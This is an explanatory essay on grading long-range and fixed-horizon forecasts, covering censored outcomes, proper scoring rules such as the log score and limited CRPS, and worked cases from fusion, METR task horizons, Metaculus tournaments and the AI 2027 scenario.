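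In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) collected remarks on fusion power from 45 texts published between 1985 and 2022. Their fitted curve for a demonstration plant gives a wait of 19.3 years around 1992, 28.3 in 2002, 27.8 in 2012 and 17.8 in 2022, and they conclude that the joke that fusion always stays the same number of years away is wrong. The expected dates were therefore about 2011, 2030, 2040 and 2040, which means the date moved later for two decades and then stopped moving.

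The early part of that curve is very uncertain, because only one of the remarks about demonstration plants dates from before 2000. About two in five of the remarks about commercial plants are versions of the joke itself, but Takeda and colleagues count them as real estimates.

Some people may say "twenty years" out of habit. In Armstrong and Sotala's collection of forecasts of human-level AI, 21 of the 62 expert forecasts and 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts were for 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made. One explanation they discuss is that such a date makes the forecaster's work seem relevant but can't be proved wrong during the forecaster's career. Open Philanthropy suggests a milder explanation, that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years.

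An evaluator can't tell from a record of twenty-year claims whether the forecaster makes them out of habit or from a considered belief in a constant hazard rate. The evaluator could ask for probabilities at other deadlines, where a forecaster who believes in the constant rate should give 16 per cent for five years and 29 per cent for ten.

### Why unfinished cases have to count

Statisticians call an observation *right-censored* if they know only that an event had not happened by a certain time. The usual example is a patient who is still alive when a medical study ends. The date of a forecasted event is censored in the same way if the evaluator scores the forecast before the event happens.

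Scoring only the events that have happened favours people who forecast early dates. Suppose 100 technologies each have a constant hazard rate of 3.47 per cent a year. One forecaster correctly gives each a median wait of 20 years, and another gives 5. After ten years, about 29 of the technologies have arrived, after 4.7 years on average. On those 29, the five-year forecast is off by an average of 2.5 years and the correct 20-year forecast by 15.3. The score leaves out the 71 technologies that have not arrived, which would show that the five-year forecast was too early.

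Treating the scoring date as the event date doesn't solve the problem. If the evaluator records the other 71 technologies as arriving in year ten, the average wait becomes 8.5 years. Among forecasters with constant hazard rates, the best log score goes to someone whose median is 5.9 years. Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022), in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, prove more generally that a log score that treats every case as an observed event can rank a false distribution above the true one.

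### The log score for "not yet"

A better method is to score what the evaluator knows. Let c be the time from the forecast origin to the scoring date, S(c) the probability the forecaster gave to "not yet" at that time, and f(t) the density the forecaster gave to an event at time t. The score is

- ln S(c), if the event has not happened by c;
- ln f(t), if the event happened at time t, before c.

Higher scores are better. S(c) includes any probability that the event will never happen. If only the 29 events among the 100 technologies are scored, the five-year forecaster leads by a total of 26. Adding the other 71 technologies puts the correct forecaster ahead by 47.

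*Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves that this score is proper. For a given scoring date c, the possible outcomes are each moment up to c and "later than c". The score is the ordinary log score over these outcomes, so honest forecasts have the best expected score. If this holds for every scoring date, it also holds on average when the date is random. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (Yanagisawa, 2023) also proves that a version of the log score is strictly proper, meaning only the true distribution gets the best expected score.

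The proof requires that the scoring date not depend on when the event will happen, beyond what the forecaster already knew. This holds if the evaluator fixes the date in advance. It could fail if, say, a funder stops tracking technologies whose research is going badly. The censored cases would then be unusually far from success, and a forecaster could score better by stating a distribution other than the true one.

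An evaluator also has to score every unfinished case. Zobolas and colleagues show that the log score can become improper if there is some chance that neither the event nor the end of observation ever comes. Their formula gives such cases no score. Suppose the true chance of "not yet" at some deadline is 60 per cent, so that 60 of 100 cases are unfinished. If a third of those 60 drop out of the record, the evaluator sees 40 unfinished cases out of 80, and a forecast of 50 per cent scores best. Scoring every unfinished case as "not yet" on a fixed date avoids this.

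The log score also works well for forecasters who revise every year, because the evaluator can score each forecast on just the year that follows it. The probability of sixty event-free years is the product of sixty one-year probabilities, so the yearly log scores add up without counting any year twice. Someone who always says "twenty years" loses 0.0347 for each year without the event, or 2.08 over sixty years, which is the natural logarithm of 8.

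### Adding up the deadlines that have passed

The other method uses Brier scores. A distribution over dates gives a probability F(s) = 1 − S(s) for every deadline s, and by the scoring date the evaluator knows the outcome for every deadline up to c. Adding up their Brier scores gives

∫₀ᶜ (F(s) − 1{t ≤ s})² ds,

where 1{t ≤ s} is 1 if the event had happened by s and 0 otherwise. This is the CRPS limited to elapsed time. It is in years, and lower is better. If nothing has happened yet, it is simply the sum of the squared probabilities F(s)².

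The evaluator has to include the deadlines between the event and the scoring date, c, for the same reason that a time average should cover a question's planned life, and has to stop the sum at c. Avati, Duan and colleagues (2018) proposed a "survival-CRPS" in *Countdown Regression* that stops at c only if the event has not happened by then, and otherwise includes all later deadlines without limit. They claimed that this score was proper, but Rindt and colleagues showed that it isn't.

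The survival-CRPS counts probabilities for deadlines after the scoring date c only if the event has happened by c, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by claiming to be certain that it will happen by c. For a technology with a true median of 20 years and a scoring date ten years ahead, an honest forecaster expects a score of 3.35, where lower is better. A forecaster who gives the same probabilities for the first ten years and then jumps to 100 per cent expects 1.24. If the sum stops at c, both expect 1.24 and nobody gains by exaggerating.

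*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) derives the limited CRPS from a general rule, which is to censor the forecast in the same way as the outcome and then apply an ordinary proper score. The resulting score is proper if the scoring date is fixed in advance. It is also proper if the date is random, provided that the date is known for every case and is independent of the event time given the forecaster's information.

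When a patient dies during a study, medical researchers often don't know the censoring time, which is when that patient would otherwise have left the study. They therefore have to estimate how likely patients are to stay, and weight the scores accordingly. If some kinds of patient leave sooner than others, the usual weighted Brier score can rate a false distribution better than the true one. In one of Rindt and colleagues' examples, the false distribution scores 0.204 and the true one 0.220, where lower is better.

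Jonkers and colleagues also warn against calculating the weights from the forecast being judged. In one of their simulations, some scores weighted this way ranked the true distribution last of five. Someone scoring technology forecasts on a known date doesn't need these weights.

Neither the log score nor the limited CRPS can test what a forecaster said about years that have not come yet. Two forecasters who agree on the first ten years get the same score at ten years, even if one expects the event in year eleven and the other thinks it will probably never happen. Jonkers and colleagues similarly point out that a medical study that follows patients for two years can't by itself check a five-year forecast.

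### Two forecasts of one event

Suppose two forecasters predict the same event from the same origin, each with a constant hazard rate. The first has a median of 5 years and the second a median of 20. If the event has not happened after six years, the first had given that outcome a probability of 2^(−6/5) = 0.435, and the second 2^(−6/20) = 0.812. The second forecaster's probability is 1.87 times as high, a lead of 0.62 in log score.

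If the event then comes exactly eight years after the origin, the five-year forecaster takes the lead. That forecaster gave the moment a density of 0.0457 per year, which is 1.74 times the twenty-year forecaster's 0.0263. Each event-free year multiplies the twenty-year forecaster's relative position by 1.11, but the event multiplies the five-year forecaster's by 4, because that forecaster's hazard rate is four times as high. The five-year forecaster therefore wins if the event comes within 13.3 years of the origin.

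The limited CRPS is slower to change.

| Scoring date | Event | Log score, 5-year median | Log score, 20-year median | Limited CRPS, 5-year median | Limited CRPS, 20-year median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | Not yet | −0.83 | −0.21 | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| 8 years | Has just happened | −3.09 | −3.64 | 1.55 | 0.17 |
| 12 years | Happened at 8 years | −3.09 | −3.64 | 1.81 | 2.17 |
| 20 years | Happened at 8 years | −3.09 | −3.64 | 1.92 | 4.85 |

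When the event happens, all the deadlines scored so far have passed without it, so the twenty-year forecaster still has the better CRPS. The five-year forecaster takes the lead only about three years later, after several deadlines by which the event had happened. An evaluator who uses the limited CRPS should therefore keep scoring after the event.

Both leads are weak evidence. Someone who initially found the two forecasters equally credible should give the twenty-year forecaster a 65 per cent chance of having the better model after six years without the event. If the event happens at eight years, the five-year forecaster's chance becomes 64 per cent. On this one event, the five-year forecaster can lead by at most 4 to 1, even if the event happens immediately. The twenty-year forecaster would need about 29 years without the event to lead by 20 to 1.

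### When the forecaster gave only a median

Many published forecasts give only one date. Even if the evaluator can treat that date as a median, many distributions have the same median. The table shows three with a median of 20 years. The first has a constant hazard rate, the second uses the formula for an uncertain rate, and the third is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 years, which would suit a project with a schedule.

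| Distribution | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 40 years | Median wait after 10 event-free years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 16% | 29% | 75% | 20 years |
| Uncertain hazard rate | 20% | 33% | 67% | 30 years |
| Project with a schedule | Under 1% | Under 1% | Over 99% | 10 years |

If the forecaster says "twenty years" again a decade later, that is exactly what the first distribution implies, sooner than the second implies, and ten years later than the third implies. Without the full distribution, an evaluator can't tell whether the forecaster has changed their mind.

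Evaluators can still score a median, but only crudely. Jonkers and colleagues move any date later than the scoring date back to the scoring date, then take half the absolute error as the penalty. If the evaluator scores at 6 years and the event hasn't happened, a median of 5 years gets a penalty of 0.5, while medians of 20 and 200 years both get zero. If the event happens at 8 years and the evaluator scores at 20, a median of 5 years gets a penalty of 1.5 and a median of 20 years gets 6.

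Treating the median as a probability helps even less. A median of 20 years means a 50 per cent chance that the event will happen within 20 years, and a 50 per cent forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Each of the 41 failed claims in the opening example therefore scores 0.25, the same as if it had succeeded.

Old forecasts often don't state even a median. Armstrong and Sotala replaced each range of dates with its midpoint, and used the date given for partial or superhuman AI when that was all a forecaster predicted. Takeda and colleagues also used midpoints, so "8 to 28 years" became 18. These choices let researchers plot a collection of forecasts, but they remove the uncertainty that a proper score needs.

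### From a date to a set horizon

A full distribution over dates can also provide forecasts for a fixed-horizon record. The evaluator chooses a horizon h, such as ten years, and takes from every forecast, whatever its median, the probability F(h) that the event happens within that time. Once that time has passed, the evaluator scores each probability with the ordinary Brier score.

If the forecaster stated only a few points of the distribution, the evaluator can fill the gaps between them by assuming a constant hazard rate, as when converting probabilities to a common horizon. Beyond the last stated date, the evaluator would have to guess how the distribution continues.

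An evaluator may also want to know what an old forecast implies from a later origin. If t years have passed without the event, the implied probability for the next h years is

(F(t + h) − F(t))/(1 − F(t)).

Suppose a forecast made in 2010 gives an event a 10 per cent chance of happening by 2020 and a 50 per cent chance by 2030. If the event has not happened by 2020, the forecast then implies a (0.5 − 0.1)/0.9 = 44 per cent chance by 2030, rather than the original 50. The forecaster's own estimate in 2020 may differ, since they may have learned other things in the meantime. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi informative priors* presents Davidson's main result in this conditional form, as an 8 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2036 given that it has not arrived yet.

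## How can AI forecasts made a set number of years ahead be graded?

An evaluator can grade a forecast of an AI model's test score much like a forecast of wind power. But researchers often revise or abandon an AI test within a year or two, so the evaluator has to settle more details in advance. The procedure has five steps.

1. Record the forecast and its origin, then leave it alone. If the forecaster changes their mind a month later, that is a new forecast with a shorter horizon.
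2. Write down exactly what will count as the outcome, including the version of the test, who will run it, and what happens if the test changes or disappears.
3. Group the forecast with others made about the same distance ahead, and average scores only within a group.
4. On the day of the forecast, extend the existing trend to the target date. This extrapolation is the benchmark for a skill score.
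5. When the target date arrives, score the forecaster's whole distribution with a proper score such as the CRPS.

### A forecast for the end of 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's METR task horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. On 14 January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest task horizon any model would have at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 per cent chance of more than about 40. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a task horizon of about five hours, as she explains in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

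In February METR estimated the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. Cotra wrote that her forecast already looked much too low and guessed that models would pass 100 hours by the end of the year if METR could still measure them. This guess has a horizon of ten months, so it belongs in a separate group, and the January forecast stays at 24 hours.

The outcome is less clear. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests on 20 November 2026, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, the outcome is at the 80th percentile of Cotra's forecast. This result is provisional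 because the target date is 31 December and her forecast was about the older tests.

The benchmark is the trend in the METR task horizon, which had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Opus 4.5 was released thirteen months before the end of 2026, so the trend gives 5 × 2^(13/7) = 18 hours by then. Researchers at the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, were then using a doubling time of 5.5 months, which gives 26 hours. By April they had cut it to between 4 and 4.5 months (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Four months would give 48 hours, but a forecast made in January shouldn't be graded against a trend estimated in April.

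Because the METR task horizon grows by doubling, the evaluator should measure errors in doublings, which are logarithms to base 2. Cotra's three numbers are almost evenly spaced on this scale, so a bell curve with a standard deviation σ of 0.84 doublings fits them well. For a bell curve,

CRPS = σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where z is the error divided by σ, and Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal curve. The table gives the CRPS in doublings for three possible outcomes (lower is better). Each trend has the same spread as Cotra's forecast, so only the medians differ.

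| Outcome | Cotra (24 hours) | 7-month trend (18 hours) | 5.5-month trend (26 hours) | 4-month trend, with hindsight (48 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| 40 hours | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| 100 hours | 1.59 | 2.00 | 1.48 | 0.67 |

If the outcome is 40 hours, Cotra's skill is 0.41 against the seven-month trend but −0.18 against the 5.5-month trend. Both benchmarks were available in January, so the evaluator has to choose one then. Even so, a single forecast would be weak evidence of her skill.

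### Metaculus's AI tournament

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament of 111 AI forecasting questions from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 questions had resolved unambiguously, and Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed Metaculus's combined forecast for each as it stood when the question closed.

The forecasts showed no overall bias, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies, though chance could explain that.

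When the forecasters expected too much progress, the outcome fell below their 10th percentile more often than between the 10th percentile and the median. In well-calibrated forecasts, outcomes fall between the 10th percentile and the median four times as often as below the 10th percentile, so these distributions were too narrow. Some questions were also weak measures of AI progress. One was about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations rather than train AI.

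Open Philanthropy found an average log score of 0.70 for the tournament's questions, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus (higher is better). A forecast that spreads its probability evenly over a question's whole range scores zero. Peter Mühlbacher, a researcher at Metaculus, objected that the comparison was unfair. Many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before they resolved, while most Metaculus questions close near their resolution, so the tournament's closing scores often graded forecasts made much further ahead.

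Mühlbacher suggested comparing time-averaged scores, though he expected a broadly similar result. Time averages would be fairer because they include early forecasts on the ordinary questions, but they would still mix forecasts made over different horizons. A better comparison would score forecasts made the same length of time before each question resolves, such as one year.

He also objected to a finding that 70 per cent of the forecasts beat the even spread. Even a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice beats an even spread only two times in three, because it gives less probability to rare totals such as 2 and 12.

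Open Philanthropy found no sign that scores changed with the horizon, but the test was weak because it mostly compared questions less than a year ahead with questions about two years ahead. The 95 per cent range for the effect was −0.002 to 0.002 per unit of horizon. If the unit was a day, the score could have fallen by as much as 0.7 a year, which equals the average score.

Metaculus's wider record on AI questions looks better, but it is compared with a weak benchmark. Metaculus's own analysis used time-averaged scores for 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones.

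| Forecast | Brier score, yes-or-no questions | CRPS, numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community median | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus's weighted forecast | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| No knowledge (50 per cent, or an even spread) | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The community's skill is 0.17 on the first kind of question and 0.44 on the second. In reply to a claim that its AI forecasts were near chance, Metaculus showed by simulation that even a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. But an even spread over a range that the question writer chose is easy to beat, and the analysis did not compare the forecasts with a trend extrapolation, which would have been a harder test.

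Hobbhahn's essay about the same tournament, *The next five years*, compared forecasts with trend lines for two benchmarks, one for image recognition and one for language modelling. The forecasts for 2021 were far too low, and models passed them well before the questions resolved. Forecasts for 2026 again showed slower progress than a straight line through past results. Hobbhahn suggested that forecasters might be too cautious, but also that the last few points on a benchmark might be the hardest to gain.

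### Forecasts from 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute has since compared forecasts from a later tournament with simple trends. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The table, from the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability (%) each group gave to the AI outcomes that occurred.

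| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2 | 25 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the experts did so by less, and their log score was better by about 1.0 per question. The four questions are much weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because faster progress in language models would push all four results the same way. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

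In both groups, individual members failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was much better than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

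The institute also runs a repeated survey of AI experts. According to jessicata, who collects and grades AI predictions each year, the panel forecast in 2025 that AI would use 7 per cent of US electricity in 2030, up from 1 per cent, and that people would use AI in 18 per cent of their working hours, up from 2 per cent. Because the same panel answers new rounds of questions, its forecasts could eventually form records for several fixed horizons.

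### One year ahead

One-year forecasts can be graded sooner. At the end of 2024, AI Digest surveyed 421 people about AI progress by the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience with AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results. The last column shows the forecast gain as a percentage of the actual gain, so 100 per cent would be exactly right.

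| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 44% |

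The forecasters did well on benchmarks overall but badly underestimated revenue. Part of the revenue error came from the starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue in August 2024 instead of the true total at the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8 times. Even from the correct start, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

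The date of each forecast mattered even within this short survey. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score rose from 2 to about 24 per cent. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was too low before the announcement and slightly too high after it. An evaluator who treats all the forecasts as if they were made on the same date would mistake some of this difference in information for a difference in skill.

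About a third of the respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the outcome. These ranges contained it 87 per cent of the time for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 70 per cent for Cybench and 58 per cent for revenue. So the forecasters' main weakness was underestimating how fast revenue could grow, rather than general overconfidence. But each percentage depends on a single outcome, so the 111 ranges for revenue are not 111 independent tests.

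Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. Their median estimates were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for autonomy and 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, which gave the median estimates an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 per cent on every question would have scored.

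Cotra came third in this survey. In Planned Obsolescence, she says she somewhat overestimated benchmark results and greatly underestimated revenue. AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey for 2026. If they ask the same questions each year, they will build a record of forecasts with a fixed one-year horizon.

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review, publishes predictions for the coming year and later marks each as a hit, a partial hit or a miss. For 2024 to 2025, it claimed a hit for predicting that no challenger would meaningfully weaken Nvidia's position in AI chips. A rule that always predicts no change would have made the same prediction. Without probabilities and benchmark forecasts, a count of hits mostly reflects how bold the predictions were.

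Jessicata found that most of the 2025 predictions in the collection overestimated progress, whereas forecasts in the 2022 tournament tended to underestimate it. As jessicata points out, people who make notable short-range predictions tend to expect impressive AI, so this sample can't show whether forecasters in general were too optimistic.

Vague forecasts also cause disputes about what the forecaster meant. In early 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months. Jessicata marked this forecast false "in the relevant sense", and readers then argued about whether Amodei had meant lines of code, useful code, or code at Anthropic.

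Even a forecast that includes a number may be too vague to grade. Another prediction in the collection is that models will work autonomously for eight-hour days by mid-2026. METR's February estimate of 12 hours would make this correct at a 50 per cent success rate, but at 80 per cent the best result in early 2026 was about four hours.

### Grading a scenario by its pace

A scenario describes one possible future in detail, without probabilities. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published on 3 April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate its own development and then far surpass people during 2027. It includes many numbers that an evaluator could check.

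The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, grades it by pace. A pace of 1 means the world is moving as fast as the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, in the scenario, the leading AI company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so the pace on this measure was roughly a third.

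*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from September 2025, estimated that, after six months, the world was about one month behind the scenario. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress was at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace.

The figure depends heavily on how the evaluator combines the predictions. Averaging by category gave between 58 and 66 per cent. Counting each of the 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. These are higher because seven of the predictions were about computing power, where the scenario was mostly on pace. The AI Futures Project preferred averaging by category, reasoning that most of its uncertainty is about what a given amount of computing power can achieve. That reason is sensible, but it would have been better to set a firm rule in April 2025 than to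 choose one after seeing the results.

It can also be unclear which forecast to grade. The METR task horizon, measured at an 80 per cent success rate, was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the project's 2025 model. But the graph published with the scenario contained an error and showed a faster path, and the horizon was growing at only 0.66 times that pace. An evaluator who grades the forecast as published has to use 0.66. The 1.04 figure is useful for judging the underlying model.

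In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimated pace to between 70 and 90 per cent (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They had also dropped older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of the scenario's worst misses was among these: SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5. The estimated pace may therefore have risen partly because the project changed what it was grading.

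One of the lowest grades, a pace of 17 per cent, was for how much AI was speeding up AI research. One of the graders said in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that the grade was low mostly because the project had lowered its estimate of the starting speed-up. A forecast's starting value needs to be frozen too, because a later correction to it can look like slow progress.

A pace below 1 also doesn't prove that the forecasters were wrong. When they published the scenario, 2027 was their single most likely year for general AI to arrive, but their medians were later. So even if their full distributions were calibrated, the world would probably have moved more slowly than the scenario. Pace helps update a scenario, but it can't replace a score for the full distribution.

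### When the test changes or disappears

Many of these results come from tests that changed after people made their forecasts. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and a tenth of them rely on live web pages. The end-2025 score for RE-Bench covers only five of its seven tasks. OpenAI supplied the starting score of 24 per cent for FrontierMath. Epoch AI, which supplied the final score, had measured the same model at no more than 18.7 per cent.

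The best remedy is to keep a copy of the original test and run new models on it. If that is impossible, the evaluator can run several models on both versions and estimate a conversion between the scores. For example, if three models have METR task horizons of 4, 8 and 16 hours on the old tasks and 5, 10 and 20 hours on the new ones, a result of 40 hours on the new tasks corresponds to about 32 on the old. The conversion is most reliable within the range that both versions can measure, and a new model may well be above that range.

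Sometimes the measure a forecast depends on is discontinued before the forecast can be graded. The AI Digest survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025 and the question never resolved. Cancelling a question is fair if the reason has nothing to do with the answer. But researchers often abandon a benchmark because models have become too good at it. Cancelling those questions removes cases of fast progress from the record, which favours forecasters who expected slow progress.

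The evaluator can instead treat the last result as a censored outcome. If researchers stop running a test after a model scores 93 per cent, and scores on it can only rise, the final result would have been at least 93 per cent. The log score then uses the probability the forecaster gave to 93 per cent or more, as it does with "not yet" for an event.

Developers can also lose interest in one category of a test that is still in use. The benchmark questions Hobbhahn studied covered only models trained without additional data, and he expected most future models to use such data. If developers stop working on a category, its record may stall while AI keeps improving. A forecaster who predicts the stall deserves credit for a correct answer, but not for foreseeing slow AI progress.

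A benchmark may also leave out much of the work people care about. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal company data to estimate that models complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80 per cent success. METR-style estimates for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long. These ratios are rough because Naam had to adjust OpenAI's figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. A forecaster could still be right about the METR task horizon and very wrong about useful work, so the evaluator should record the two separately.

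### Scores near the ceiling

On a test with a maximum score, the last few percentage points can be much harder to gain than those in the middle. An evaluator can correct for this by converting percentages to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of correct to wrong answers. On that scale, a rise from 95 to 98 per cent is about eight times as large as a rise from 50 to 53. In percentage points, the forecasters' error on Cybench was nearly three times their error on SWE-bench Verified, but in log-odds it was slightly less than twice as large. The CRPS is still proper on this scale if the evaluator chooses the scale beforehand.

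Using log-odds means assuming that a perfect score is possible, but some tests contain faulty questions that no model can answer correctly. Other tests have a maximum score that forecasters overlook. Epoch AI estimates that the highest possible average on RE-Bench is about 1.82, but some survey respondents forecast higher averages. The organizers could have prevented this by stating the limit.

The METR task horizon has no fixed maximum, but METR can run out of hard tasks. In February its tests included only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The 95 per cent range for Opus 4.6's task horizon was therefore wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. That is 3.6 doublings, while the middle 60 per cent of Cotra's forecast covered only 1.4. With an outcome this uncertain, an evaluator could barely tell a good forecast from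 a bad one.

The evaluator can calculate the score for several outcomes within the measured range and report how much it changes. If the ranking of two forecasters depends on which outcome is right, the fair conclusion is that the test couldn't separate them. Harder tasks are the lasting solution, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

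### Calendar time and doublings

The amount of AI progress in two years can vary. The table shows how many times the METR task horizon doubles in two years at three different doubling times. The last is the recent doubling time that Faisal reports.

| Doubling time | In one year | In two years | In ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 | 3.4 | 17.1 |
| 4 months | 3.0 | 6.0 | 30.0 |
| 3.6 months | 3.3 | 6.7 | 33.3 |

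If a forecaster assumes a doubling time of seven months and the true one is four, the forecast is too low by 1.3 doublings after one year (a factor of 2.4 in hours) and 2.6 doublings after two (a factor of 5.9). After ten years it would be too low by 12.9 doublings, a factor of about 7,400. A two-year forecast can therefore be further off when the doubling time is four months than when it is seven. A two-year forecast at a seven-month doubling time covers as many doublings as a forecast of about 14 months at a four-month doubling time.

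The evaluator can record both the calendar horizon and the number of doublings expected when the forecast is made. Any grouping by doublings should use the expected number rather than the actual one. Grouping by the actual number would put forecasts that missed an acceleration into the "long-range" group, and make long-range forecasts look worse for that reason alone. We saw the same problem when analysts grouped yes-or-no questions by how long they took to resolve.

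Forecasts that span the same number of doublings may not be equally hard either. Building a data centre takes months or years however fast software improves, so calendar time may be the better scale for forecasts of computing power. If it is unclear which scale suits a measure, the evaluator can compare each forecaster with a trend extrapolation made on the same day, since a change in the pace of progress makes the extrapolation less accurate too.

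Such a change may now be happening. On 5 November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test results, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

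The estimate surprised several forecasters. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's figures to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. By this measure the world was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in August they had graded it as behind the scenario. Even in their most aggressive August forecast, a speed-up this large by November had a less than 4 per cent chance. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

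If the reported outcome is correct, a probability of 4 per cent gets a log score of −3.2, a severe penalty for a forecast with a horizon of about three months. But the outcome is itself an estimate, and outsiders can't check it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. METR also warned that progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow and that its index covers tasks that are easy to check. Naam cites an analysis by two economists in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. An evaluator should mark the August forecast as probably a bad miss and wait for better evidence before giving it an exact score.

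### Does success at one year predict success at ten?

An evaluator could test this directly by measuring whether people's skill at one-year forecasts correlates with their skill at ten-year forecasts. The tournaments described here are too recent for that, because forecasts from the 2022 tournament won't be ten years old until 2032.

The closest evidence compares people's short-range accuracy with their long-range beliefs. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their forecasts of catastrophic risks by 2100. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform human workers by 2030 were about as accurate at forecasting benchmarks as those who expected it later (p = 0.39). So short-range accuracy doesn't currently help us choose between long-range views. We can't yet tell whether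 it predicts long-range accuracy, because nobody knows which of those views are right.

There is good reason to doubt that scores on short-range forecasts will predict accuracy on long-range ones well. Suppose two people at the end of 2026 both expect the METR task horizon to double every four months for two years. One expects this to continue, and the other expects the doubling time to lengthen to a year after 2028. Their forecasts for one and two years ahead are identical, so they will get the same scores for those years. For ten years ahead, the first expects 30 doublings and the second 14, so the first forecast is more than 65,000 times as large.

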